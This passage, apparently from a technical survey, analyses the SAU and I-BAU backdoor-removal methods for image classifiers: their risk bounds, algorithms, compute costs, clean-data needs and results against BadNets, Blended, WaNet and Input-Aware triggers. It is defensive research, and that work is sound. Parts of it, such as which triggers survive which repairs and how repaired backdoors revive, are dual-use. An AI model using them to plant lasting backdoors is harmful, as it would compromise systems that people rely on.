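Wei and colleagues define a third quantity, sub-adversarial risk, which is stricter about what counts as an error. Let $f_\theta$ be the model under repair, $f_{\text{bd}}$ the poisoned model, $\varepsilon$ the change to one picture, and $D_s$ the clean pictures outside the target class on which the trigger works in the poisoned model. A picture $x$ with true class $y$ adds one to the count if some $\varepsilon$ in $S$ satisfies

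$$\begin{cases} f_\theta(x+\varepsilon)=f_{\text{bd}}(x+\varepsilon)\neq y & \text{when } x \text{ is in } D_s,\\ f_\theta(x+\varepsilon)\neq y & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Dividing the count by the number of clean pictures outside the target class gives $R_{\text{sub}}$. The result is

$$R_{\text{bd}}\le R_{\text{sub}}\le R_{\text{adv}}.$$

The proof considers one picture at a time. Suppose the trigger makes the model under repair classify a cat as a plane. If the cat is in $D_s$, the poisoned model also classifies the triggered picture as a plane, so that picture is a shared adversarial example and $R_{\text{sub}}$ counts it. If the cat is outside $D_s$, $R_{\text{sub}}$ counts it because it counts any error there. So $R_{\text{sub}}$ counts every successful attack. The right-hand inequality holds because every picture that $R_{\text{sub}}$ counts has an adversarial example, and $R_{\text{adv}}$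 counts every picture that has one.

For example, suppose there are ten pictures outside the target class and the trigger works on nine of them in the poisoned model. After some repair, the trigger still works on two of the nine. The search finds shared adversarial examples for four of the nine, and some adversarial example for all ten. Then $R_{\text{bd}}=0.2$, $R_{\text{sub}}=0.5$ and $R_{\text{adv}}=1$.

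The two upper bounds are equal at the start of the repair. The two models are still identical, so every adversarial example fools both in the same way and is therefore shared. $R_{\text{sub}}$ becomes the tighter bound only as the repaired model's weights move away from the poisoned model's.

### Two approximations for an unknown trigger

The defender cannot compute $R_{\text{sub}}$, because $D_s$ depends on the trigger and the target label. Wei and colleagues make two substitutions.

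They first treat every picture outside the target class as if the trigger worked on it, and so count only shared adversarial examples. This can miss errors on pictures where the trigger failed. The shortfall is at most the fraction of such pictures, $1-A$, where $A$ is the poisoned model's ASR on the clean set. They then include the pictures of the target class, since the defender cannot identify them. The result is the shared adversarial risk, $R_{\text{share}}$, the fraction of all clean pictures for which $S$ contains a shared adversarial example.

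Neither substitution preserves the upper bound exactly. If a fraction $s$ of the clean set belongs to the target class, combining the two gives

$$R_{\text{bd}}\le \frac{R_{\text{share}}}{1-s}+(1-A).$$

The poisoned BadNets model on CIFAR-10 had an ASR of 95.03%, and $s=0.1$ because the target is one of ten classes. If the repair brings $R_{\text{share}}$ down to 2%, backdoor risk can be at most $0.022+0.050$, or about 7%. Even if $R_{\text{share}}$ were zero, the bound would still allow a backdoor risk of 5%.

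A weak backdoor makes the bound useless. Wei and colleagues trained one WaNet model with 1% of the data poisoned, and its ASR was 12.63%. The upper bound on backdoor risk is then at least 87%, far more than the model's risk before the repair. SAU still lowered the ASR to 1.23%, so the method can work even when the bound gives no useful guarantee.

The bound has other practical limits. It covers only the clean set, whereas Zeng and colleagues give theorems about new pictures for I-BAU. It is also stated for the worst change in $S$, but a short gradient search may miss a shared adversarial example, so a low measured $R_{\text{share}}$ could mean that the search failed.

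### The inner search

$R_{\text{share}}$ is a count of images and has no useful gradient, so SAU replaces it with smooth losses. The search for shared adversarial examples uses two such losses.

The misclassification loss is the average cross-entropy of the two models on the true class:

$$L_{\text{adv}}=\tfrac12\big[-\log p_y(x+\varepsilon;\theta)-\log p_y(x+\varepsilon;\theta_{\text{bd}})\big].$$

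It rises as both models move away from the true answer. The agreement loss is $L_{\text{share}}=-\text{JS}$, where JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two models' lists of class probabilities. This divergence is 0 when the lists are identical and reaches 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, when they have no class in common. For each picture, the search looks for the $\varepsilon$ in $S$ that maximises

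$$0.01\,L_{\text{adv}}+L_{\text{share}}.$$

A weight of only 0.01 is enough to separate shared examples from the rest. The table gives the objective's value for the cat when each model puts 99% probability on its answer. The remaining 1% goes to dog if the answer is cat, and to cat otherwise.

| Poisoned model | Model under repair | Objective with weight 0.01 | Objective with weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
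| Cat | Cat | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Plane | Plane | 0.046 | 4.61 |
| Plane | Dog | −0.640 | 3.92 |
| Cat | Dog | −0.614 | 1.67 |

A picture that fools both models into the same wrong class scores highest under either weight. With a weight of 1, however, a picture that fools them into different classes scores nearly as high, and a search that stops early could easily end there. With a weight of 0.01, the penalty for disagreement outweighs the gain from fooling the models, so such a picture scores lower than the unaltered cat picture.

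The agreement loss has no effect on the first batch of pictures because the two models are still identical, so the divergence and its gradient are zero for every $\varepsilon$. For this batch, the search amounts to an ordinary adversarial attack on the poisoned model. The agreement loss starts to affect the search after the first weight update.

### The outer update

The outer loop trains on each clean picture and on its perturbed version, with a different loss for each. The clean picture gets the usual cross-entropy loss, which preserves accuracy. For the perturbed version, let $\tilde y$ be the class that the poisoned model chose. If $\tilde y$ is the true class, the loss is zero. Otherwise it is

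$$L_{\text{sar}}=-\log\big(1-p_{\tilde y}(x+\varepsilon;\theta)\big).$$

Suppose the poisoned model classifies the perturbed cat image as a plane. If the model under repair gives plane a probability of 0.9, the loss is 2.30. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.1 it is 0.11. The loss therefore heavily penalizes the model under repair for sharing the poisoned model's wrong answer, and the penalty shrinks as it gives that answer a lower probability.

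The procedure, which Wei and colleagues call Algorithm 1, alternates between the two loops:

1. Copy the poisoned model. Freeze the original and repair the copy.
2. Take a batch of clean pictures and start a separate perturbation for each one.
3. Run projected gradient ascent on the inner objective for five steps.
4. Record the class that the poisoned model assigns to each perturbed picture.
5. Update the weights of the copy to lower the sum of the clean loss and $L_{\text{sar}}$.
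6. Repeat with the next batch, for as many passes over the clean set as planned.

### Settings

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Search steps per batch | 5 |
| Limit on the change to any pixel value ($\ell_\infty$) | 0.2 |
| Step size of the search | 0.2 |
| Weight of the clean loss | 1 |
| Weight of $L_{\text{sar}}$ | 1 |
| Weight of $L_{\text{adv}}$ | 0.01 |
| Weight of $L_{\text{share}}$ | 1 |
| Passes over the clean set | 100 for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, 20 for Tiny ImageNet |

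In their preprint, Wei and colleagues update the weights using the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.0001. They say the repair takes effect long before the last pass, so a defender can stop earlier.

The search is coarse because the step size equals the limit. If the search starts from zero, the first step moves a pixel value of 0.50 to 0.30 or 0.70. Each later step either leaves it there or returns it to 0.50, from where it can move out again, so the search chooses among only three values per pixel. Wei and colleagues chose the large step to speed up the search, and it seems to do no harm. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, the average ASR after repair was 2.51% with the default step and 2.68% with a step of 0.1.

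The choice of norm also made little difference there. An $\ell_2$ limit of 5 gave an average ASR of 2.40%, and an $\ell_1$ limit of 300 (on the sum of all changes) gave 2.71%. Average clean accuracy stayed between 89.9% and 90.4% in all four configurations.

Some networks have batch normalisation layers, which rescale the network's internal values using a mean and a spread estimated from the training pictures. A mixture of clean and perturbed pictures distorts these estimates, and a small clean set makes the distortion worse. Wei and colleagues therefore keep the estimates fixed during the repair, and do the same when they run I-BAU and ordinary adversarial training.

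### No implicit hypergradient

SAU treats the perturbations as constants when it updates the weights. It uses no solver and no indirect term, so each update is an ordinary training step.

This shortcut has less theoretical support than ordinary adversarial training does, because SAU's two loops use different losses. The inner loop maximises a mixture of misclassification and agreement, and the outer loop minimises $L_{\text{sar}}$, so Danskin's theorem does not apply even if the inner search finds the exact maximum.

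One can also argue that nothing is missing, because SAU's search uses only the signs of the gradients, as Fast-AT does. The derivative of the perturbation with respect to the weights is therefore zero almost everywhere, though the perturbation can jump when a sign flips.

Zeng and colleagues blamed part of the instability of plain adversarial training with universal perturbations on leaving out the indirect term of the hypergradient. SAU leaves it out too, but its learning curves were much steadier than those of ordinary adversarial training over five runs on Tiny ImageNet. This suggests the choice of examples had more effect on stability than adding the term would, but Wei and colleagues did not test this.

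### Universal, targeted and spatial versions

The theory also works with one perturbation for the whole clean set. It then needs the additional assumption that the trigger is a fixed change added to every picture. The defender looks for a single $\varepsilon$ that produces shared errors on as many pictures as possible, and the resulting universal sub-adversarial risk $R_{\text{usub}}$ satisfies

$$R_{\text{bd}}\le R_{\text{usub}}\le R_{\text{uadv}}\le R_{\text{adv}},$$

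where $R_{\text{uadv}}$ is the worst error rate that any one shared perturbation can cause. This bound is at least as tight as the picture-by-picture one. It fits the fixed patches and blended images that I-BAU has in mind, but the guarantee no longer covers sample-specific triggers.

A defender who can estimate the target label, for instance with Neural Cleanse, can tighten the bound by counting only shared errors where the predicted class is the target. With several triggers, the proof still holds if $D_s$ contains only pictures on which every trigger works. That makes $D_s$ smaller, so the first of the two approximations can introduce more error.

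The definition of a shared adversarial example does not depend on how the defender alters the picture. Wei and colleagues built a spatial version of SAU that shifts pixels instead of recolouring them. On Tiny ImageNet, this version cut WaNet's ASR to 0.70%, compared with 85.75% for standard SAU, but left BadNets' ASR at 99.81%. A combined version, which randomly picks one type of change for each batch, brought both ASRs below 0.5%. Its clean accuracy on the WaNet model was 51.14%, against 54.65% for standard SAU.

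An attacker who expects SAU could try to make shared adversarial examples harder to find by training the poisoned model adversarially. Wei and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with three attacks, training the poisoned models to resist changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value. SAU still lowered the average ASR from 96.52% to 2.44%. Its search can change each value more than six times as far, which is probably why the adversarial training did not protect the backdoors. Wei and colleagues did not test an attacker who trains against changes as large as SAU's.

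### What each half of SAU contributes

SAU differs from ordinary adversarial training in both its search and its weight update, so Wei and colleagues tested all four combinations of the two methods' searches and updates. They ran each combination for 20 passes on Tiny ImageNet models and repeated each experiment five times. The table gives clean accuracy and then ASR, in per cent. LF is the low-frequency attack.

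| Search | Weight update | BadNets | Blended | LF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | SAU's loss | 50.60 / 0.27 | 51.47 / 1.02 | 51.31 / 0.72 |
| Shared | Ordinary | 37.21 / 0.30 | 38.35 / 1.77 | 36.68 / 0.17 |
| Ordinary | SAU's loss | 53.05 / 28.57 | 53.16 / 69.22 | 52.57 / 68.65 |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 46.66 / 2.48 | 46.39 / 38.03 | 46.69 / 13.68 |

The shared search removes the backdoor. Both rows that use it have an ASR below 2% on every attack, whichever weight update follows. Its advantage is clearer on Blended than on BadNets, because ordinary adversarial training also does well on BadNets but leaves an ASR of 38.03% on Blended.

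Keeping the shared search but replacing SAU's loss with ordinary training on the true labels lowers clean accuracy by about 13 points. Wei and colleagues attribute the drop to forcing the model to learn too many adversarial examples. The perturbations are large, and ordinary training requires the model to recognise every perturbed picture, while SAU's loss requires only that it stop giving one particular wrong answer.

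Combining an ordinary search with SAU's loss fails, and the formula for $L_{\text{sar}}$ suggests why. The search attacks only the model under repair, so the poisoned model may still classify the resulting picture correctly, which makes the loss zero. The poisoned model may also assign it to a wrong class to which the model under repair gives little probability, which makes the loss small. Much of the training is then just retraining on clean pictures, which preserves accuracy but leaves most of the backdoor in place.

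SAU still lowers accuracy somewhat, and most of that loss may have nothing to do with the backdoor. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, repeated the CIFAR-10 repair of BadNets with eleven random seeds. SAU brought the ASR to 5% or less every time and lowered the poisoned models' accuracy by 1.39 points on average. They then ran the same repair on twin models trained with only ten poisoned images, too few to plant the backdoor, and those lost 2.70 points.

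This fits the way SAU starts. Even a model without a backdoor has adversarial examples, and at first its frozen copy shares all of them, so SAU trains against ordinary weaknesses. The drop in accuracy also depends on the model's initial accuracy. The twins that lost 2.70 points began at 93.71%, while twins that began at 91.50% because of a different training schedule showed no clear loss. Xu and colleagues conclude that SAU moves this type of network towards a particular accuracy, so a small reported loss may only mean that the poisoned model had low accuracy to begin with.

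### When a different wrong answer counts as success

$L_{\text{sar}}$ falls whenever the model under repair stops agreeing with the poisoned model, even if its new answer is also wrong. Suppose the model under repair gives a perturbed cat a probability of 0.90 for plane, 0.08 for dog and 0.02 for cat. A gradient step on this loss lowers the score for plane and raises the other scores in proportion to their current probabilities, so the score for dog rises four times as much as the score for cat.

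After two steps applied directly to the scores, with a step size of 1, the probabilities are 0.37 for plane, 0.58 for dog and 0.05 for cat. The repair has succeeded by SAU's measure, but the model classifies the cat as a dog. With the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which uses the true class, three steps raise the probability of cat to about 0.60. In a real network the clean pictures also affect the prediction and may move the perturbed cat back to its own class, but SAU's objective does not require this.

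The results contain large gaps between ASR and R-ACC. On Tiny ImageNet, SAU cut the ASR of the Blended attack to 0.06%, but R-ACC was only 25.27%. The model misclassified the other 74.67% of triggered pictures into classes the attacker had not chosen. It classified 50.30% of ordinary pictures correctly, so the trigger still halved its accuracy.

Part of that drop could come from the blended image obscuring the photograph, but that does not explain a drop with a small patch. The table compares SAU with Neural Cleanse on VGG19, an older 19-layer network. Each row covers one poisoned model.

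| Poisoned model | Repair | Clean accuracy | ASR | R-ACC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, CIFAR-10 | SAU | 86.71% | 0.08% | 32.77% |
| BadNets, CIFAR-10 | Neural Cleanse | 87.86% | 1.00% | 88.01% |
| Input-Aware, GTSRB | SAU | 96.48% | 0.01% | 11.34% |
| Input-Aware, GTSRB | Neural Cleanse | 96.71% | 0.02% | 94.22% |

The pictures are still recognisable with the trigger in place, since the models repaired by Neural Cleanse classify them correctly. In the GTSRB case, SAU lowered R-ACC, the share of triggered images assigned to their true class, from 22.35% in the poisoned model to about half that. DER does not include R-ACC, so it is almost the same for the two GTSRB repairs, at 88.34 for SAU and 88.33 for Neural Cleanse.

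SAU does not always leave this gap. On CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18, a variant of ResNet-18, the repaired model had an R-ACC of 88.81% after a BadNets attack, nearly equal to its clean accuracy of 89.31%. With VGG19, the same attack and repair method gave the 32.77% in the table. The ablation reports only clean accuracy and ASR, so it does not show how much R-ACC the ordinary weight update would have recovered.

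How much the gap matters depends on the use. An attacker who wanted the model to read a stop sign as a speed limit can no longer choose the answer, but one who only wanted the car to miss the stop sign may still succeed. A low ASR may also be temporary. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that brief retraining with a few poisoned pictures revived backdoors in models repaired by SAU and two other methods.

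A defender cannot measure R-ACC without the trigger, but can use the inner search as a rough substitute. After the repair, the defender can search for changes that make the poisoned model misclassify held-back clean pictures, then count how many of the altered pictures the repaired model classifies correctly. If the repaired model mostly gives new wrong answers, the defender could add a small amount of ordinary training on the altered pictures and watch clean accuracy closely, because switching completely to ordinary training lowered it by 13 points.

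## Compute time, memory and clean images needed

I-BAU and SAU both take more compute per batch than ordinary retraining because they run a search before every weight update. The unit of compute here is a pass. A forward pass runs a batch of images through a network, and a backward pass computes the gradients. An ordinary training step takes one of each.

### Passes per weight update

In I-BAU, each step of the search for a perturbation takes one forward and one backward pass. Another forward and backward pass at the final perturbation gives the gradients for the weights and the perturbation. Each solver iteration then differentiates the perturbation gradient, which takes about two passes if the program has kept the intermediate results. Turning the solver's result into a correction to the weight gradient takes about two more.

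In SAU, each search step takes a forward and a backward pass through both the poisoned model and the model under repair. After the search, the poisoned model classifies the perturbed images, and the weight update takes a forward and a backward pass on both the clean and the perturbed images. The table is based on five search steps for both methods and five solver iterations for I-BAU.

| Stage | I-BAU | SAU |
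|---|---|---|
| Search for the perturbation | 10 | 20 |
| Recording the poisoned model's answer | – | 1 |
| Solver iterations and correction | 12 | – |
| Ordinary gradient for the weights | 2 | 4 |
| Total passes | 24 | 25 |

Each method therefore takes about as much compute per batch as twelve ordinary training steps. Total compute differs because the methods go over the clean set a different number of times. One round of I-BAU over 5,000 images takes 120,000 single-image passes through the network. SAU's default of 100 epochs over 2,500 images takes 6.25 million, about 50 times as many.

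That gap is smaller in practice. Wei and colleagues also ran SAU on CIFAR-10 for just ten epochs over the clean set, and both the attack success rate and the shared adversarial risk still fell. This run takes 625,000 single-image passes, while I-BAU with BackdoorBench's defaults of ten rounds and ten solver iterations would take about 850,000 on the same 2,500 images.

### Memory

Unrolling, which means differentiating through every step of the perturbation search, uses more memory than I-BAU's implicit hypergradient. Each perturbation depends on the previous one and on the weights, so unrolling has to store the network's intermediate results from every step, not just the last.

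Zeng and colleagues estimate that computing the response Jacobian takes at most twice the memory of one ordinary gradient, however many steps the search runs. They estimate that unrolling takes $K\cdot T$ times as much memory as one gradient, where $K$ is the number of rounds and $T$ is the number of search steps per round. But a program can delete the stored steps after each weight update, so unrolling should need only about $T$ times as much.

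The small VGG network in their experiments gives an idea of the amounts. Its convolutional layers output 114,688 values for a 32×32 picture, or 0.46 MB at four bytes per value. Counting only these outputs, a batch of 256 pictures would need the following:

| Picture size | One gradient | I-BAU, at most | Unrolling ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 | 0.12 GB | 0.23 GB | 1.2 GB |
| 224×224, same layers | 5.8 GB | 11.5 GB | 57.5 GB |

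Avoiding unrolling saves memory, but this matters little for 32×32 images because most graphics cards could handle unrolling at that size. For 224×224 images, the saving can determine whether the repair fits on one card.

SAU treats the perturbations as constants, so it has nothing to unroll. It needs a frozen copy of the poisoned model, which takes about 47 MB for a ResNet-18 with 11.7 million weights. During the search it also holds the intermediate results of both models, so its peak memory is about twice that of ordinary training.

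### Measured run times

Zeng and colleagues measured how long each defence took to bring the attack success rate below 20% against attacks with one trigger and one target. The defences included Neural Cleanse, fine-pruning, DeepInspect, TABOR and neural attention distillation (NAD). DeepInspect and TABOR reconstruct triggers, as Neural Cleanse does, and DeepInspect trains a generative network to produce them. NAD uses a teacher network to guide the retraining of the poisoned model.

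| Defence | CIFAR-10 (seconds) | GTSRB (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| I-BAU | 6.82 | 7.84 |
| Fine-pruning | 45.33 | 83.78 |
| NAD | 79.90 | 79.14 |
| Neural Cleanse | 384.92 | 1,864.96 |
| DeepInspect | 394.38 | 472.21 |
| TABOR | 1,123.31 | 3,529.70 |

In the table, the fastest rival to I-BAU on CIFAR-10 is fine-pruning, which took 6.6 times as long, and the fastest on GTSRB is NAD, which took 10.1 times as long. These figures do not support the claim in Zeng and colleagues' abstract that I-BAU is more than 13 times faster than the most efficient rival.

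The times for fine-pruning are also hard to interpret. In the same paper's accuracy results, fine-pruning got ASR below 20% for only one of the seven single-target attacks on CIFAR-10 and for none on GTSRB. There should therefore be no average time to reach that threshold on GTSRB, unless the timing runs used different settings. With fine-pruning excluded, I-BAU is 10 to 12 times faster than NAD, the next fastest method on both datasets. This fits the theoretical estimate by Zeng and colleagues, who put NAD at 60 training passes over the clean set and one round of I-BAU at five. Their estimate for I-BAU counts only the solver iterations, not the search.

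Neural Cleanse and TABOR search for a trigger for each class separately, so their running time grows with the number of classes. Neural Cleanse took about 38 seconds per class on CIFAR-10 and 43 seconds per class on GTSRB, which has 43 classes. At the GTSRB rate, a search over 1,000 classes would take about 12 hours, even with images this small. I-BAU runs one search for all classes and took only 15% longer on GTSRB than on CIFAR-10.

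The seven-second figure applies only to attacks that I-BAU repairs in one round. At the same speed, the seven-trigger CIFAR-10 model, which used more than 200 rounds, would take at least 23 minutes, and the 100 rounds behind the main GTSRB results would take about 13 minutes. That is longer than DeepInspect, NAD or fine-pruning took in the timing table. An ASR of 20% is also a loose standard for GTSRB, where random guessing would pick the target label only 2.3% of the time.

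Zeng and colleagues do not say how many more rounds they needed on other graphics cards. Different hardware should mainly change the time per round. If it also changes the number of rounds, the repair may be sensitive to small numerical differences, so a defender should not rely on the paper's number of rounds.

### Larger models

In a 2026 study, Zhu and colleagues revived backdoors in repaired models and timed several defences on CIFAR-10, including their own min-max method, BI-BAU. I-BAU and SAU were slightly faster than BI-BAU, while the methods that reconstruct triggers were the slowest.

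Pruning methods were usually faster than all of these, so I-BAU no longer has the speed advantage it had in 2021. One of them, CLP, removes suspicious channels without using any data and took about two seconds. But it repaired models poorly, leaving an average attack success rate of 55.13% across eight attacks on ResNet-18 and lowering average clean accuracy from 89.91% to 70.35%.

Zhu and colleagues also timed BI-BAU on ViT-B/32, a much larger transformer. Both runs in the table lasted 20 passes over the data.

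| Network | Baseline | BI-BAU | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 308 s | 418 s | 36% |
| ViT-B/32 | 578 s | 947 s | 64% |

The baseline labeled "standard training" is probably standard adversarial training, on which BI-BAU is built, because a method that searches for perturbations would be very unlikely to take only 36% more compute time than training without a search.

The ViT-B/32 timing covers only BI-BAU and its baseline on CIFAR-10 images, so it is little help in predicting how long I-BAU or SAU would take on detailed photographs. A defender can estimate those times from the pass counts instead. If one ordinary training pass over the clean set takes 30 seconds, a round of I-BAU with five search steps should take about six minutes. Twenty passes of SAU, the number it uses for Tiny ImageNet, should take about two hours.

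### How many clean images

Zeng and colleagues used clean sets of different sizes to repair a CIFAR-10 model containing the Trojan watermark backdoor. Before the repair, the model's clean accuracy was 84.92% and its attack success rate (ASR) was 99.96%.

| Clean images | I-BAU, ACC / ASR | Neural Cleanse, ACC / ASR | DeepInspect, ACC / ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 83.58% / 3.42% | 81.76% / 6.02% | 82.88% / 7.24% |
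| 2,500 | 82.21% / 6.96% | 78.39% / 6.53% | 80.63% / 10.07% |
| 500 | 80.07% / 5.20% | 78.24% / 25.66% | 80.17% / 1.14% |
| 100 | 76.90% / 4.00% | 84.10% / 99.92% | 69.51% / 1.12% |

I-BAU still removed the backdoor with fewer clean images, but the model became less accurate. With 100 images, ten per class, accuracy fell by eight points. This was still the best result at that size, since Neural Cleanse left the backdoor intact and DeepInspect reduced accuracy by 15 points. With 500 images, DeepInspect was slightly better than I-BAU at both removing the backdoor and preserving accuracy.

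The experiment tests only one trigger, probably an easy one to find. Zeng and colleagues observe that I-BAU finds the two Trojan triggers more easily than others because the attacker optimised them. A hundred images may not be enough for a harder-to-find trigger.

SAU shows a similar pattern on CIFAR-10 models that Wei and colleagues repaired after BadNets, Blended and low-frequency backdoor attacks. The table averages their results over the three attacks. Average clean accuracy was 92.66% before the repair.

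| Clean images | Average ACC | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 89.51% | 2.70% |
| 1,000 | 88.69% | 3.54% |
| 500 | 86.48% | 3.47% |
| 50 | 69.50% | 4.44% |
| 10 | 49.97% | 9.00% |

The low ASR in the last two rows is not evidence of a good repair. With ten images, the model that had the Blended backdoor reached an ASR of 0.00% but classified only 43.54% of clean images correctly. A model damaged this badly may rarely predict the target class for any image.

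SAU's default clean set is 5% of the training data, which is 250 images per class for CIFAR-10 but only 25 for Tiny ImageNet. A defender whose dataset has many classes should therefore count images per class as well as the total. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, accuracy was still fairly good at 50 images per class and poor at five, but the results do not show where between the two it drops sharply.

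### Where the clean images come from

The published results for I-BAU and SAU use clean images from the same dataset as the training data. A real defender may have to collect new photographs or generate them. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, tested how much this matters. They kept the clean set at 5% of the training data and changed only its source:

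- clean images picked out of the poisoned training set
- images from the same dataset that they had held back from training
- images from a generative model
- images with altered brightness, to imitate different lighting
- for CIFAR-10, photographs from the larger ImageNet collection, shrunk to the same size.

One study tested seven defences, including SAU but not I-BAU, against seven attacks and repeated each experiment five times. Every defence preserved clean accuracy best when it used images from the training set. Accuracy fell significantly with generated, brightness-altered or external images.

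The effect on the backdoor was less consistent. Unfamiliar images sometimes removed it better, for example when the defender simply retrained a model with a Blended backdoor. This is probably because these images push the weights further from their poisoned values. When the training images already worked well against an attack, unfamiliar images made the attack success rate more variable and sometimes raised it.

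Methods that retrain the whole network lost more accuracy than methods that change only a few parts of it. SAU and I-BAU both retrain the whole network, so I-BAU would probably be sensitive to the source as well.

SAU's experiments draw the clean set from the training data, so its published accuracy is somewhat optimistic for a defender who has to collect new images.

Clean images drawn from the training set could also include poisoned ones, a risk the experiment does not account for. A random sample of 2,500 images from a training set with 10% poisoning would contain about 250 poisoned images. A filter that catches 99% of them would still leave two or three with the attacker's labels, and training on those would work against the repair.

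For defenders whose only clean images differ from the original training data, the 2025 study proposes guided input calibration, which uses the poisoned model to guide learning a transformation that brings the images closer to that data. Wei and colleagues report that it substantially improved the repairs across the different image sources.

Wherever the clean images come from, the defender should measure clean accuracy on images from the setting where the model will run. If the test images share the unusual lighting or style of the clean set, measured accuracy can stay high even though accuracy in that setting has fallen.

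## Results by family of attack

The clean set mostly affects how much accuracy the model loses in a repair. Whether the repair removes the backdoor depends more on the trigger. Published results for I-BAU differ sharply on several triggers, partly because research groups set up their tests differently.

### How the researchers tested

Zeng and colleagues ran most of their tests on a small VGG network. They poisoned 20% of the training data, which they describe as a severe case for the defender, and gave the defender 5,000 clean images from the test set. Wei and colleagues used PreAct-ResNet18, poisoned 10% of the training data and gave the defender 5% of the training set as clean images. They took the attacks, and the settings for rival defences including I-BAU, from BackdoorBench. They repeated the tests on VGG19 and with 5% poisoning.

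Zeng and colleagues decided when to stop I-BAU on CIFAR-10 by comparing its test accuracy with that of the best competing method. The CIFAR-10 results therefore come from a favorable point in the repair, and a defender might stop at a different one.

Zhu and colleagues (2026) retested I-BAU and SAU on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, comparing them with their own method, BI-BAU. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), who had no repair method of their own to promote, retested I-BAU but not SAU in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*. They ran each repair three times and saved the model after different numbers of rounds. From each run, they kept the model with the highest clean accuracy among those with an ASR of 10% or less, and they excluded runs in which no model qualified. Their averages show how well I-BAU can do when someone who knows the trigger chooses the round.

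### Fixed patches

In tests by Zeng and colleagues on CIFAR-10, I-BAU lowered the ASR of BadNets from 98.28% to 12.30% and clean accuracy from 84.94% to 83.35%. It lowered the ASR of the Trojan square trigger to 9.82% and that of the Trojan watermark trigger to 3.42%. TABOR and Neural Cleanse reduced the ASR of BadNets slightly further, to 8.12% and 8.76%. On GTSRB, the ASR of BadNets was 3.32% after I-BAU, and clean accuracy rose from 97.69% to 99.38%, probably because the 5,000 clean images served as extra training data.

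With PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, I-BAU and SAU were almost equal on BadNets. Wei and colleagues report an ASR of 1.21% for I-BAU and 1.53% for SAU, each with about two points of accuracy lost. The methods separate on other models:

| Poisoned model (BadNets, 10% poisoning) | ASR after I-BAU | ASR after SAU |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 25.72% | 0.08% |
| GTSRB, PreAct-ResNet18 | 0.02% | 0.01% |
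| Tiny ImageNet, PreAct-ResNet18 | 98.31% | 0.53% |
| Tiny ImageNet, VGG19 | 100.00% | 0.06% |

On Tiny ImageNet with PreAct-ResNet18, I-BAU lowered clean accuracy by 3.56 points and left the backdoor almost intact.

Some patch backdoors are easy to remove, so a low ASR against them is weak evidence for a particular method. In tests by Song and colleagues, I-BAU reduced the ASR of BadNets on CIFAR-10 to 3.57% and lowered accuracy by 2.28 points. Ordinary retraining on the clean images reduced the ASR to 3.00% and lowered accuracy by 0.56 points.

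### Blended images

I-BAU worked less well against the Blended attack. Zeng and colleagues report that it left an ASR of 12.96% on CIFAR-10, and Wei and colleagues report a similar 13.99% on PreAct-ResNet18. But I-BAU left 59.86% on VGG19, and Zhu and colleagues measured 46.40% on ResNet-18. SAU left 6.14% on PreAct-ResNet18, 1.32% on VGG19 and 8.00% on ResNet-18.

The blended trigger fits within SAU's perturbation set. BackdoorBench mixes 20% of a second image into the original, which changes each colour value by $0.2(k-x)$, where $k$ is the second image's value and $x$ is the original's. Both lie between 0 and 1, so no value can move by more than 0.2, which is SAU's limit. The change differs from picture to picture because blending also dims the original, so I-BAU's single shared perturbation can only approximate it.

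Results on GTSRB vary too much for this to be the whole explanation. After I-BAU, the Blended attack still succeeded 86.45% of the time on PreAct-ResNet18 but only 0.79% of the time on VGG19, compared with 1.79% after SAU.

### Small-norm and low-frequency triggers

Only Zeng and colleagues tested the small-norm triggers. On CIFAR-10, I-BAU reduced ASR from 100% to 9.54% for the $\ell_0$ version and to 7.48% for the $\ell_2$ version, and accuracy fell by less than two points in each case. On GTSRB, ASR ended below 0.5% for both.

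I-BAU's worst single-target result on CIFAR-10 in the same paper was against the low-frequency trigger. I-BAU reduced ASR from 99.24% to 18.30%, while fine-pruning reduced it to 9.44%. This was the only one of the seven single-target attacks on which fine-pruning worked.

Wei and colleagues found the same weakness with PreAct-ResNet18, where the attack success rate was 21.83% after I-BAU and 4.18% after SAU. The gap was much wider on VGG19 (79.10% after I-BAU and 6.43% after SAU) and on Tiny ImageNet with PreAct-ResNet18 (88.04% and 0.97%). Smooth and blended patterns both spread over the whole picture, but no test isolates the property that makes either hard for I-BAU.

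### Warping

I-BAU's formula does not cover warping attacks such as WaNet, which add no fixed pattern to the image. Zeng and colleagues still used I-BAU to reduce WaNet's attack success rate to 10.80% on a poisoned PreAct-ResNet18 that they downloaded from the attack's inventors.

Other groups also found that I-BAU works against warping attacks on CIFAR-10. Song and colleagues report an attack success rate of 1.46% after the defense. Zhu and colleagues report 2.80%, but accuracy fell from 87.28% to 82.46%. In the same test, SAU reduced attack success to 1.82% and accuracy to 80.08%. Wei and colleagues found that SAU caused no accuracy loss on their own warped CIFAR-10 model. SAU's clearest failure is still on warped Tiny ImageNet images.

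### Sample-specific triggers

The Input-Aware attack should also be hard for a method that searches for one shared change. Zeng and colleagues found that I-BAU lowered the attack's ASR from 99.20% to 9.58%, while accuracy fell only from 87.28% to 86.46%. Zhu and colleagues measured an ASR of 4.30% after I-BAU, but Wei and colleagues measured a surprisingly high 63.36% on CIFAR-10. SAU lowered the ASR to 1.27% in Wei and colleagues' test and 6.80% in Zhu and colleagues' test.

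This attack is a better test than BadNets because ordinary retraining does not remove it. Song and colleagues could not reduce the attack success rate (ASR) to 10% by retraining alone on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or GTSRB. I-BAU succeeded in seven of nine runs on the same datasets.

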